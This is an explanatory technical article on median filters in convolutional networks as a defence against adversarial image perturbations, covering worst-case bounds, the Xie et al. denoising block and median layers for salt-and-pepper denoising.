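# Median filtering inside convolutional networks as a defence against adversarial perturbations

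## What do median filters and adversarial attacks each do?

A median filter replaces each value in a grid with the median of the values around it. Engineers have used it since the 1970s to clean specks out of pictures. A convolutional network is a kind of neural network, common in image recognition, that passes an image through many layers of small sliding windows. Someone who alters an image very slightly can make such a network label a digital clock as a space heater. Researchers call these alterations adversarial perturbations. Median filtering inside the network is one proposed defence against them. The reasoning is that a perturbation looks like noise in the network's intermediate grids of numbers, so a filter that removes noise from pictures might also remove it there.

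Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, using ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that median filters helped, but called training networks that contain them "an open problem". Later evidence is mixed. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "noise" for both what the filter was designed to remove and what an attacker adds, which are rather different.

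### The filter

Huang and colleagues (1979), in *A Fast Two-Dimensional Median Filtering Algorithm*, give the standard definition of a median filter, in which the output at each position is the median of the grey levels in an m × n window centred on that position. Both m and n are odd, so there is a single middle value. They name the statistician John Tukey as among the first to suggest smoothing signals this way. Speech and image researchers took up the idea in the mid-1970s, and Weiss (2025), in *Fast Isotropic Median Filtering*, still calls median filtering a cornerstone of computational image processing.

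Take a 3×3 window on a dark patch of an image, with one white speck in the middle:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | 11 |
| 12 | 255 | 13 |
| 12 | 14 | 11 |

In order, the values are 11, 11, 12, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14, 255. The fifth of the nine is 12, so the filter replaces 255 with 12. The mean of the same window is about 39.2, a grey that none of its pixels has. Making the outlier more extreme doesn't change the median. If the centre value were 10,000, the median would still be 12, while the mean would rise to 1,122.

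The speck is an example of salt-and-pepper noise, also called impulse noise, which Hlaváč's *Image preprocessing in the spatial domain, local neighborhood operations* defines as random occurrences of black and white pixels. Florida State University's *Median Filters for Digital Images* attributes it to outside interference or a poorly configured sensor. Linear filters handle this noise badly. A linear filter computes each output as a weighted sum of the values in the window, with the same weights everywhere. In the 3×3 mean filter, all nine weights are 1/9. The white speck falls inside nine windows and adds about 27 to the output of each, so the filter spreads all of the speck's extra brightness over a grey patch three pixels wide.

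The median avoids this as long as corrupted pixels make up less than half the window. With four bad values out of nine, the fifth in order must still lie between the smallest and largest clean values. Random noise rarely corrupts more than four. If each pixel has an independent 5% chance of corruption, about one 3×3 window in 30,000 contains five or more bad pixels. The University of Edinburgh's tutorial *Median Filter* shows a 3×3 filter removing all the noise from a picture in which each bit had a 1% chance of flipping, with almost no damage to the rest. At 5% per bit, which alters far more than 5% of the pixels, some specks survive. A 7×7 window removes them but leaves the picture blotchy, while three passes of the 3×3 filter also remove them and lose less detail.

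The median filter is also known for preserving edges. Suppose a vertical boundary separates a region of 10s from a region of 200s. A 3×3 window centred just on the dark side holds six 10s and three 200s, so its median is 10. One column further along, the proportions reverse and the median is 200, so the boundary is unchanged. A mean filter produces 73 and 137 in those two columns, which turns the sharp step into a ramp. Harvey Mudd College's *Median Filter* states that the filter replaces features smaller than half the window and keeps larger ones.

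### Where it does worse

The same rule explains the damage a median filter does. A bright line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine positions in a 3×3 window, so the filter deletes it as it does specks. A mean filter would blur the line to a third of its contrast, but a later step could still find it. The corner pixel of a bright square also goes dark, because its window contains only four bright values, including its own. Repeated filtering makes this worse. *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis* (2019) describes edges that stay sharp over many passes while the corners become rounder. Florida State University notes that a cross-shaped window leaves corners intact where a square one erodes them.

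Dense noise is a more serious problem. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, usually a modest one, so there is no minority of extreme values for the ranking to exclude. For independent Gaussian noise and a large window, the variance of the median is about 1.57 times that of the mean, so the median needs 57% more pixels to do equally well. The University of Edinburgh tutorial reports that the median sometimes looks worse than the mean on heavy Gaussian noise. Yang, in *Median Filters and Their Applications to Image Processing*, states that the filter generally reduces noise better when the noise distribution has a heavier tail, meaning that extreme values turn up more often.

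The median filter's advantage at edges depends on the noise level, and the step from 10 to 200 above had no noise. Arias-Castro and Donoho (2009), in *Does median filtering truly preserve edges better than linear filtering?*, compared median and linear filters on images with edges and the same level of noise in every pixel. They measured the worst-case mean squared error as the image width n grows. With the best window for each filter, both errors shrink at the same rate, n^(−2/3). When the noise is about as large as the step, values from the two sides of the edge overlap in the ranking, and the median drifts from one level to the other across the whole width of the window, much as the mean does. The median has a large advantage only when the noise per pixel is very low. Arias-Castro and Donoho therefore suggest filtering lightly with a small window first, then again with a larger one. Together,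 the two passes reduce the error at the faster rate of n^(−6/7).

### The network around it

A convolutional layer slides a small window over its input, multiplies the values inside by a set of weights, and adds up the results. This is the linear filter again, except that training sets the weights. Each set of weights produces one channel of output, a grid of numbers called a feature map. A layer typically has dozens or hundreds of channels. Most networks then apply a simple function to each sum, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

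A convolution can reproduce a mean filter exactly, but no single convolution can reproduce a median, because the median is not linear. For example, the lists (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) both have median 0, but their sum (0, 1, 1) has median 1. A network can apply the median before or after the ReLU and get the same result. This is because the median filter, as Weiss notes, is invariant to monotonic transformations, which never reverse the order of two values, and the ReLU is one of them.

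Pooling summarises each window by one number, usually the maximum or the mean, and often moves the window two or more positions at a time so that the map shrinks. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so information can bypass the block.

### Perturbations and their limits

An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to a correctly classified input x but that the network gets wrong. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) sets out the usual measures of closeness. The perturbation is δ = x′ − x.

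- The ℓ∞ size is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. An attacker under an ℓ∞ limit can alter every value in the image, each by a little.
- The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²), which limits the total and leaves the attacker to decide how to spread it.
- The ℓ0 size is the number of values that change at all. It puts no limit on how far each one moves.

The limit is written ε. A common choice is an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). In 8-bit pixel values, that is eight steps up or down, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Xie and colleagues allowed 16 steps in their ImageNet experiments.

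The standard way to find a perturbation under such a limit is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs the network's loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label y, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. From a starting point x₀, it repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ]

The gradient shows which direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only whether the gradient is positive or negative, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step α. The projection Π then clips each value to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range. With ε = 8 and α = 2 in pixel steps, a value of 120 whose gradient stays positive goes to 122, 124, 126 and finally 128. Xu and colleagues describe PGD as the older basic iterative method with random starting points added. In the targeted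 version, the attacker picks a wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead.

More steps usually make an attack stronger. Xie and colleagues tested their networks with attacks of 10 to 2,000 steps. A single setting of PGD can still fail for reasons as simple as a badly chosen step size, so many later studies use AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes and different losses, a search for the nearest misclassified point, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under all four. A network's robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under a stated attack.

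### Defences, and how they can look better than they are

Adversarial training trains a network on images perturbed by an attack. It looks for weights θ that minimise the average over the training data of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the limit. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD is used to approximate it. For each batch of images, Xie and colleagues ran 30 PGD steps against the current network and then updated the weights once, using only the perturbed images. This takes roughly 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. Without any added filter, their ResNet-101, a standard network with skip connections, took about 38 hours to train on 128 graphics processors.

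The significance of a robust accuracy figure depends on what the attacker knew about the network. A white-box attacker has full access to the network, including its weights and gradients. Without this access, a black-box attacker uses the network's outputs or builds examples on a substitute network, since perturbations made for one network often fool another.

An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence. Xu and colleagues give the example of an attack on a filter that turns each pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5. The attacker submits an image in which every pixel is 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks plain grey to a person, but the filter turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

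Adaptive attacks are meant to expose gradient masking, where a defence looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attack, although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Xu and colleagues describe the case of defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the smoothed outputs of a first, then changes the last layer in a way that hides the gradients. One attack then needed larger perturbations, but later work broke the defence with a small modification of that attack and also with a black-box attack.

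### Two kinds of noise

Salt-and-pepper noise changes a few pixels at random by large amounts, whereas the usual ℓ∞ perturbation changes most or all pixels by small amounts chosen by the attacker. The two can have nearly the same Euclidean (ℓ2) length. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per image. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, while turning a single black pixel white gives one of about 1.73.

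Attacks under an ℓ0 limit resemble salt-and-pepper noise. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that an ℓ0 attack changed 1.9% of the pixels by up to 0.650, while the basic iterative method changed 99.3% by at most 0.008. They also placed a 2×2 median filter in front of an ImageNet network and tested it against attackers who did not know about it. Accuracy rose from 0% to 85% on the ℓ0 examples, but only from 0% to 28% on the basic iterative method's. The number of pixels changed does not fully explain this difference, because the same filter brought accuracy to between 75% and 81% on another ℓ∞ attack that also changed most of the pixels. That attack keeps lowering its own limit until it can no longer succeed, so its examples are probably so narrowly misclassified that almost any disturbance corrects them.

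A median filter may not reduce dense noise, which changes every value in the window. If all nine values are 12 and a perturbation moves each one up or down by exactly 8, as a single signed gradient step does, the window then holds only 4s and 20s. The median is therefore 4 or 20, which leaves the full error of 8. If the signs were random, the mean of the same nine values would be off by about 2 on average, because most of the changes would cancel.

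## What can a median filter guarantee against a deliberately chosen perturbation?

An attacker chooses changes deliberately, so a filter's value as a defence depends on the worst output that any permitted change can produce. Its average performance on random noise is a poor guide to this. For a single 3×3 median filter, a few lines of algebra are enough to derive the worst case, which depends heavily on how the attacker's changes are limited. The nine clean values in a window, sorted as x(1) ≤ x(2) ≤ … ≤ x(9), are its order statistics, and the median is x(5).

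### A few values changed by any amount

If an attacker replaces m of the nine values with any numbers, where m is at most 4, the new median lies between x(5−m) and x(5+m), where x(k) is the kth smallest clean value. At least 5+m of the clean values are no larger than x(5+m). The attacker can change at most m of them, so at least five values in the new window are still no larger than x(5+m), and the median, which is the fifth smallest, cannot exceed it. The same argument from the other end gives the lower bound. An attacker who raises the m smallest values above all the others makes the median exactly x(5+m), so the upper bound is tight. An attacker who can replace five values can make the median any number by setting all five to that number.

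This guarantee is strong in a flat region. With 12 at the centre instead of the white speck, the dark patch from the earlier example has the sorted values 11, 11, 12, 12, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14. An attacker can change any four of these values to anything, and the median will stay between 11 and 14.

The guarantee is much weaker at an edge. In the earlier window of six 10s and three 200s, x(6) is 10 and x(7) is 200, so one corrupted value cannot change the output, but two can move it from 10 to 200. Arias-Castro and Donoho describe the values from the far side of an edge as contamination that the median has to resist. The median of nine values can tolerate four bad ones, and the three 200s already count as three of them.

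The bound also counts changes per window, whereas an ℓ0 limit counts them over the whole image. Sixteen scattered pixels in a flat region, with no more than four in any window, have almost no effect on the filtered image. If the attacker puts the same sixteen in a 4×4 block, twelve output positions have at least five altered values in their windows, and only the corners of the block are safe. Sixteen pixels are 1.6% of a CIFAR-10 image, slightly fewer than the ℓ0 attack mentioned earlier changed. Xu and colleagues describe an ℓ0 attack that repeatedly alters the pixels with the greatest effect on the network's output, wherever they lie, but an attacker who expected a median filter would have a reason to cluster the changes.

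### The breakdown point

In robust statistics, the breakdown point measures this kind of tolerance. Hampel introduced it in 1968, and Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, define a simple version for finite samples as the smallest fraction of the sample that must be replaced to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the median of n values it is ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives 5/9 for a 3×3 window and approaches one half as the window grows. For the mean it is 1/n, because replacing a single value is enough.

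One half is also the limit for any estimator that moves with the data when every value shifts by the same amount. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) proves this in a general form. For example, if five of nine values shift by a huge amount t, the resulting sample differs from the original in five values, but from the sample in which all nine have shifted by t in only four. An estimator that could tolerate five wrong values would have to stay near its original answer and also near that answer plus t, which is impossible once t is large enough.

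The breakdown point suits images less well than it seems to. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) points out that an estimator has no breakdown point when distances have an upper limit, since nothing can move it arbitrarily far. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so strictly speaking even the mean never breaks down. Changing one pixel moves the mean of nine by at most about 28. Davies and Gather (2005) defend the infinite limit, arguing that a finite threshold would make the definition less simple. That is reasonable for statistics, but adversarial perturbations do their damage with changes of only a few grey levels.

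A second tool, the influence function, describes how an estimate responds to a tiny share of contamination at a given value. *Output Distributional Influence Function* (Peltonen, Kuosmanen and Astola, 1999) compares the mean and the median on normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1. The mean's influence function grows without limit as the contaminating value becomes more extreme, while the median's never exceeds about 1.253. The paper also derives a version for median filters of length 3, 5 and 15, where the influence is again bounded, though the bound is higher for shorter filters.

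For a long median filter, however, the influence function jumps at zero. A contaminating value slightly above the centre of the data shifts the median as much as one far above it. Peltonen and colleagues warn that small fluctuations in the data can therefore make the output wiggle, although short filters are largely unaffected. The influence function is an average over random data, so it cannot rule out a deliberately chosen bad case. But it hints that such a case might be found among small changes, since they have a large effect on the median relative to their size.

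### Small changes to every value

Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker may change all nine values, so the bound for sparse changes no longer applies, and we rely instead on two other properties of the median. The median is monotone, so raising some of the values never lowers it. Adding d to every value also adds d to the median.

Let x and y be two windows whose corresponding values differ by at most d. Then xᵢ ≤ yᵢ + d at every position, and so

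med(x) ≤ med(y + d) = med(y) + d.

Swapping x and y gives the other half of the bound, so |med(x) − med(y)| ≤ d. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The median's constant is therefore at most 1 when changes are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and it is exactly 1 because adding ε to every value also raises the median by ε.

Arias-Castro and Donoho list this among the elementary properties of the median, and Krämer and Laux (2026), in *Strong Convergence of Continuous Median Filter Scheme*, prove it for weighted medians of continuous images. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, observe that the same holds for every order statistic, including the minimum and the maximum, and use this to build whole networks with provable robustness. Because it holds for every order statistic,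 the two bounds can also be combined. If an attacker moves every value by up to ε and then replaces m of them with arbitrary values, the median stays between x(5−m) − ε and x(5+m) + ε.

A median filter has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so it never magnifies the largest change in its input. This is useful inside a network, because a convolution's constant is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which training can push well above 1. But the median filter does not guarantee any reduction, and its worst-case bound under an ℓ∞ limit is no better than a mean filter's. The mean filter has the same constant because it is also monotone, and adding a constant to all its inputs adds the same constant to its output.

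Median and mean filters let different patterns through. Suppose an attacker perturbs a flat region in a checkerboard pattern, adding ε to the white squares' pixels and subtracting ε from the black squares' pixels, with each square one pixel wide. In any 3×3 window inside the region, the centre and the four corners receive the same change, and the other four pixels receive the opposite change. Five of the nine values therefore equal the centre value, so the median filter returns it and the perturbation survives intact. In the mean filter, four changes of each sign cancel, which leaves one-ninth of the centre's change, or ε/9 in magnitude.

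The table shows how much error remains in a flat region after one pass of each 3×3 filter, when pixels are changed by 8 grey levels.

| Pattern of changes | Median filter | Mean filter |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel up by 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Checkerboard of +8 and −8 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Alternate rows of +8 and −8 | 8, with the signs reversed | 2.67, with the signs reversed |
| One pixel in every 3×3 tile up by 8 | 0 | 0.89 |

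The median does better only in the last row, where the changes are sparse. A larger window doesn't help against the checkerboard, because the centre's colour has a majority of one in every square window of odd width. Filtering again doesn't help either, and *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis* gives the checkerboard as a worst case among the patterns that survive any number of passes. A 7×7 mean filter, by contrast, would cut its amplitude to a forty-ninth.

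Real images are seldom perfectly flat, but the example does not depend on flatness. Adding the ±8 checkerboard to the dark patch, with plus signs at the centre and corners, changes the nine values to 4, 5, 5, 6, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20. This raises the median by seven grey levels, from 12 to 19, but the mean by only 0.89. A steep slope does not prevent the error either. If brightness rises by more than 16 from each column to the next, the perturbation cannot change the order of the columns, so the median of the window is the median of its middle column. Two of the three values in that column are shifted in the opposite direction to the centre, so the output is off by 8 in that direction.

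The mean filter is still not a safe defence, since an attacker can always choose a pattern that it passes. But it restricts the attacker to smooth patterns, and a network may well ignore the smoothest of them, a uniform change in brightness. The median filter passes some of the finest-grained patterns as well as smooth ones.

### Changes limited by Euclidean length

When a perturbation is limited in ℓ2 norm, the median filter can enlarge it. Leaving aside the borders, the change to the whole filtered image can have a greater Euclidean length than the change to the whole input image.

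A mean filter never increases this length. Because it is linear, the change in its output is the average of nine shifted copies of the change in its input. All nine copies have the same length, and the average of vectors of equal length cannot be longer than any one of them.

For the median, consider an image built from one 3×3 tile that repeats in both directions:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 30 |
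| 80 | 50 | 20 |
| 40 | 90 | 70 |

Every 3×3 window of this image contains each of the nine values exactly once, so the filtered image is 50 everywhere. If one of the 50s rises to 58, that pixel is still the median of all nine windows that contain it, so nine output values rise to 58. The change in the image has length 8, and the change in the output has length √(9 × 8²) = 24. The mean filter would turn the same change into nine changes of 0.89, with a total length of 2.67.

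A 3×3 median filter can increase the Euclidean length of a perturbation by at most a factor of three. Each output value changes by no more than the largest change in its window, so the square of its change is no greater than the sum of the squared changes in that window. Each pixel belongs to nine windows, so the squared changes in the output add up to at most nine times the squared length of the original perturbation. For an n×n window, the same argument gives a factor of n, and an image that repeats every n pixels reaches it.

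The median enlarges a small change, but the outputs stop rising once the altered pixel reaches the next value in the ranking. If the attacker raises the 50 to 255, the nine outputs rise only to 60, which is x(6), the maximum under the bound for one corrupted value.

The mechanism behind this tile is general, although few photographs look like the tile. When the nine values in a window are all different and the changes are too small to alter their ranking, the median changes by the same amount as the pixel with the middle value. There are as many windows as pixels, so each pixel is the median of one window on average. Independent random changes of this size therefore keep the same squared length on average after median filtering, whereas a mean filter would reduce it to a ninth. An attacker can do better by altering pixels that are each the median of several windows.

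### What a convolution does to a sparse change

The median filter's one strong guarantee, against sparse changes, applies to the values the filter receives. Inside a network, these are values in a feature map, after at least one convolution has mixed the pixels. If a convolution has a 3×3 kernel with no zero weights, altering a single pixel alters a 3×3 block of outputs.

The next table shows how many altered values a 3×3 median filter then finds in its window at each position around that pixel:

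| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A 3×3 convolution spreads one changed pixel over a 3×3 block. The median filter's guarantee then fails at the centre of the block, where all nine values in the filter's window have changed, and at the four positions directly above, below and beside it, where six have changed. A second 3×3 convolution spreads the change over 25 positions, and nine windows then contain only altered values.

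Suppose the kernel is a plain 3×3 average. It spreads a white speck in a flat dark region over a 3×3 block of values, each about 27 too high. A median filter placed before the convolution would remove the speck. If the filter comes after the convolution, it corrects only the four corners of the block and leaves the other five values about 27 too high.

A median filter can still remove a change when the guarantee no longer holds. In a flat region, altering one pixel by Δ changes the nine outputs of the convolution by Δ times the kernel's nine weights, so the median at the centre changes by Δ times the median weight. A common kernel for detecting vertical edges, with columns (−1, −2, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 1), has a median weight of 0, and a median filter placed after it erases the response to a single altered pixel at every position. A kernel with 8 in the middle and −1 everywhere else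 has a median weight of −1. After this kernel, the filter reduces the peak change from 8Δ to −Δ, but leaves a change of −Δ at five positions. A layer has many channels, and an attacker needs only enough of them to let a useful change through.

Tang and Phillips (2016), in *The Robustness of Estimator Composition*, showed that when one estimator summarises separate groups of data and a second summarises the results, their breakdown points multiply under mild conditions. A median of medians therefore has a breakdown point of one quarter instead of one half. With nine groups of nine values, an attacker must corrupt five values in each of five groups, or 25 of the 81, whereas breaking a single median of all 81 would take 41. If the first step is a mean, one bad value spoils a group, so five are enough. The theorem does not cover the overlapping windows of a convolution. Overlap weakens the defence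 further, because one pixel can affect all nine values that the median compares.

The theory therefore supports using a median filter, applied directly to the input image, against an attacker who alters a few scattered pixels by any amount. It gives no comparable assurance against PGD under an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit, which can alter nearly every pixel. A network could still turn such a dense perturbation into a few large errors in some feature maps, for example because the ReLU sets many values to zero. A median filter could remove those errors, but only experiments can show how often they occur.

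## How is a median filter built into a convolutional network?

The case for filtering feature maps began with visualisations by Xie and colleagues, who ran a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections, on clean photographs and on copies that PGD had perturbed by up to 16 grey levels. In feature maps from the middle of the network, a clean photograph produced strong values mostly on the object it showed, while the perturbed copy also produced them across regions with no relevant content. The attacker's ℓ∞ limit applies to the pixels but not to the feature maps, and Xie and colleagues argue that the layers enlarge the perturbation step by step until false activations overwhelm the real ones.

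### Noise in the feature maps

Xie and colleagues concede that this noise is easy to see but hard to measure. Adding a block to a network tends to change the scale of all its feature values, so raw distances between clean and perturbed maps are a poor way to compare two networks. If one network's values are all twice as large as another's, its distances are also twice as large, even though its maps are no noisier.

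*Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) shows the same pattern in three photographs, again in a ResNet-50. *First line of defense* (2024) also has pictures of noisy maps, but its authors selected some of them because they illustrated the effect best. Xie and colleagues say they selected their main example at random.

Measuring within a single network avoids the problem of comparing networks. *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genome* (2018) reports that the distance between clean and adversarial feature maps grew with depth for every attack tried. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) corrects for the number of values in each layer and compares adversarial perturbations with harmless changes to the image. Unusually large jumps from one layer to the next were much more frequent for adversarial perturbations, but they occurred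 at only a few points in the network. The growth is therefore real, though probably less gradual than Xie and colleagues suggest. A filter's effect may depend on where it sits relative to those jumps.

None of this shows whether the noise has a shape that a median filter can remove. In an otherwise flat map, a 3×3 median removes clusters of up to four false values, but a solid 5×5 patch loses only its corners. The maps here are 28×28, so such a patch corresponds to a square about 40 pixels wide in a standard 224×224 photograph. A few pictures are not enough to show whether small clusters or large patches of false activation are more common.

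### The denoising block

Xie and colleagues put the filter inside what they call a denoising block. The block receives a stack of C feature maps, one per channel, and processes it in three steps.

1. The median filter runs over each channel separately. At position i it computes yᵢ = median{xⱼ : j ∈ Ω(i)}, where Ω(i) is the 3×3 neighbourhood of i.
2. A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels. At each position it turns the C filtered values into C new weighted sums, using a C×C table of weights W that training sets. It takes nothing from neighbouring positions.
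3. A skip connection adds the unfiltered input back, so the output is zᵢ = xᵢ + W yᵢ.

A ResNet has four main stages, res2 to res5, each a run of residual blocks at one resolution. By default, Xie and colleagues put one denoising block after the last residual block of each stage. The maps shrink and the channels multiply along the way, as this table shows for a 224×224 input:

| Denoising block after | Map size | Channels | Weights in the 1×1 convolution |
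|---|---|---|---|
| res2 | 56×56 | 256 | 65,536 |
| res3 | 28×28 | 512 | 262,144 |
| res4 | 14×14 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| res5 | 7×7 | 2,048 | 4,194,304 |

The four convolutions add about 5.6 million weights to a ResNet-152, which has about 60 million, and the median filters add none. Because an improvement could come from the extra weights alone, Xie and colleagues also trained a network with null blocks, which are the same blocks without the filter.

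Filtering each channel separately can produce combinations of values that did not occur at any position in the input. Suppose three neighbouring positions hold the channel values (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each channel is 0, so the filter outputs (0, 0, 0), although every position had one active channel.

The skip connection has a larger effect, because it lets outliers through. Suppose a single channel is 1 everywhere except for a false activation of 9 at one position. The median filter returns 1 everywhere. If the convolution's weight is 1, the block's output is 10 at the outlier and 2 around it. The outlier is still 8 above its surroundings, but it is now five times as large as they are instead of nine times. A weight of 3 gives 12 and 4, a ratio of three. A positive weight thus strengthens whatever survives the filter, but later layers have to make use of the difference.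 A weight of −1 would remove the background and keep the outlier.

The guarantees for a bare median filter therefore do not carry over to the block. The bound on sparse changes fails because the altered value reaches the output. The block's Lipschitz constant can also exceed 1. In the single-channel example with a weight of 1, raising every input by d raises every output by 2d.

Xie and colleagues accept this to keep real detail. Each residual block ends in a ReLU, so many of the values that reach the filter are zero. When five of the nine values in a window are zero, the median is zero, and the filter erases any real response in the other four positions. After res5, the whole image is represented by 7×7 positions, so a small object might occupy only one. The skip connection preserves such responses, and the 1×1 convolution balances the filtered and unfiltered versions. Both parts proved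 necessary when Xie and colleagues removed them from blocks with a different filter.

Their pictures of cleaned feature maps show the maps just before and just after the filter. The skip connection has not yet added the noisy input back at that point, so the pictures don't show the output of the whole block. The filter in them is also non-local means rather than the median.

### Four filters for the same block

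The median is one of four filters that Xie and colleagues tried in the block. The mean filter is the simplest, equivalent to average pooling that moves one position at a time. The other two are weighted means of the form

yᵢ = (1/C(x)) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ,

where xᵢ now stands for the list of all channel values at position i, f measures how similar two positions are, and C(x) is a normalising factor. In non-local means, the sum runs over every position in the map. In the bilateral filter, it covers only the 3×3 neighbourhood.

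| Filter | Positions used | Weight of each position | Same weights for all channels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3×3 | 1/9 | Yes |
| Median | 3×3 | 1 for the middle value, 0 for the rest | No |
| Bilateral | 3×3 | Depends on similarity to the centre | Yes |
| Non-local means | Whole map | Depends on similarity to the centre | Yes |

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026), which uses these filters as a layer in front of a network, describes the median as behaving like a kernel that changes from pixel to pixel and uses only one position at a time. The classical bilateral filter also adapts to each pixel, by giving less weight to neighbours whose brightness differs from the centre's. This preserves edges but also specks. If a white speck of 255 sits among values near 12, a median filter removes it, but a bilateral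 filter leaves it in place because the neighbours receive almost no weight unless the filter tolerates very large differences in brightness.

Xie and colleagues used two similarity measures. The Gaussian version is f = exp(θ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ)/√d), where θ and φ are learned 1×1 convolutions and d is the number of channels. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the self-attention calculation that language models use. The dot-product version is f = xᵢ·xⱼ, divided by the number of positions N, and has no learned parameters.

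The dot-product version of non-local means does something quite unlike smoothing. Rearranging the sum gives

yᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ = S xᵢ, with S = (1/N) Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ.

S is a single C×C matrix, computed from the whole image and applied at every position, so the filter does not average over neighbouring positions. It strengthens combinations of channels that are common and strong across the image relative to those that are rare or weak. A median filter treats a false activation as noise when it differs from its neighbours in the same channel. This version of non-local means instead weakens a false activation when its combination of channels is unusual for the image, even if it covers a large area. Both operations are called "denoising", but success with one is little evidence that the other will work.

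### Median layers for restoring images

Xie and colleagues remark that deep networks have rarely used median filters. One of the few other early examples is an image restoration network that Liang, Deng and colleagues (2019) built in *Convolutional Neural Network with Median Layers for Denoising Salt-and-Pepper Contaminations*. It takes a picture full of black and white specks and outputs a clean one.

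An earlier approach kept the median outside the network. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *A Convolutional Neural Networks Denoising Approach for Salt and Pepper Noise*, treated every fully black or fully white pixel as noise, replaced it with a weighted sum of medians from surrounding patches, and passed the result to a three-layer network. Liang and colleagues wanted to avoid both this separate step and repeated median filtering, whose limits they showed on a standard test photograph with 70% of its pixels corrupted. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is calculated from the mean squared error (MSE) as 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE) decibels (dB). A gain of 3 dB means roughly half the MSE.

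The noisy photograph scored 6.72 dB. One pass of a 5×5 median filter raised this to 14.01 dB and ten passes raised it to 24.89 dB, but after 25 passes the score fell to 24.52 dB as the picture turned blocky. The network reached 33.07 dB.

A median filter can help even when random salt-and-pepper noise corrupts 70% of the pixels, although the median's breakdown point is about one half. The noise splits evenly between black and white, so on average 35% of the values in a window are at the bottom of the ranking and 35% are at the top, which leaves the clean values in the middle. For 25 independent pixels, a binomial calculation gives about a 12% chance that the median is still a corrupted value. This calculation assumes an even split, which an attacker has no reason to produce.

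A small experiment on a sine wave suggested how to combine medians with convolutions. Liang and colleagues corrupted half the wave's samples and tried to recover it with filters five samples wide. Repeated median filters removed the spikes but left flat steps, and repeated Gaussian filters, which take weighted averages, flattened the wave. Alternating the two gave the closest match to the original wave in both shape and mean squared error. In the full network, learned convolutions replace the Gaussian filters.

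The network begins with two median layers applied to the input image. Residual blocks follow, each with two 64-channel convolutions and a skip connection. In the first half of the sequence, more median layers sit between the blocks, and each one filters the 64 channels separately. The second half has no medians because it is meant to rebuild the detail lost in the first. Each skip connection spans only the convolutions in its own block, so nothing bypasses the medians, unlike in the denoising block of Xie and colleagues.

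Liang and colleagues trained several networks with and without the median layers, using patches from 91 images at noise levels from 10% to 90%. The table gives the average PSNR in dB on BSD300, a set of 300 photographs, first without the median layers and then with them.

| Network | 30% of pixels corrupted | 50% corrupted | 70% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 plain convolutional units | 31.15 → 33.82 | 30.15 → 32.01 | 28.88 → 29.37 |
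| 16 residual blocks | 40.38 → 40.89 | 36.55 → 36.93 | 31.98 → 32.23 |
| 32 residual blocks | 36.86 → 40.90 | 36.86 → 37.28 | 32.22 → 32.40 |

The network with medians does better in all nine comparisons, and the medians add no weights that could explain the gains. However, the 32-block network without medians has the same score, 36.86, at 30% and 50% noise. The score at 30% is probably a copying error, since a network half as deep scored 40.38 there, so the apparent gain of 4 dB at that level is not reliable evidence. The other gains for residual networks range from 0.18 to 0.51 dB, or 4% to 11% less squared error. The plain network gained more, with 46% less error at the lowest noise level. The table has only one score for each setting, so we can't tell how much the smaller gains would vary between training runs.

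The comparison also adds all the median layers at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the two that act on the raw image from the effect of those between the residual blocks. The two on the raw image could account for much of the gain, because the specks there are still isolated pixels, on which a median filter works best.

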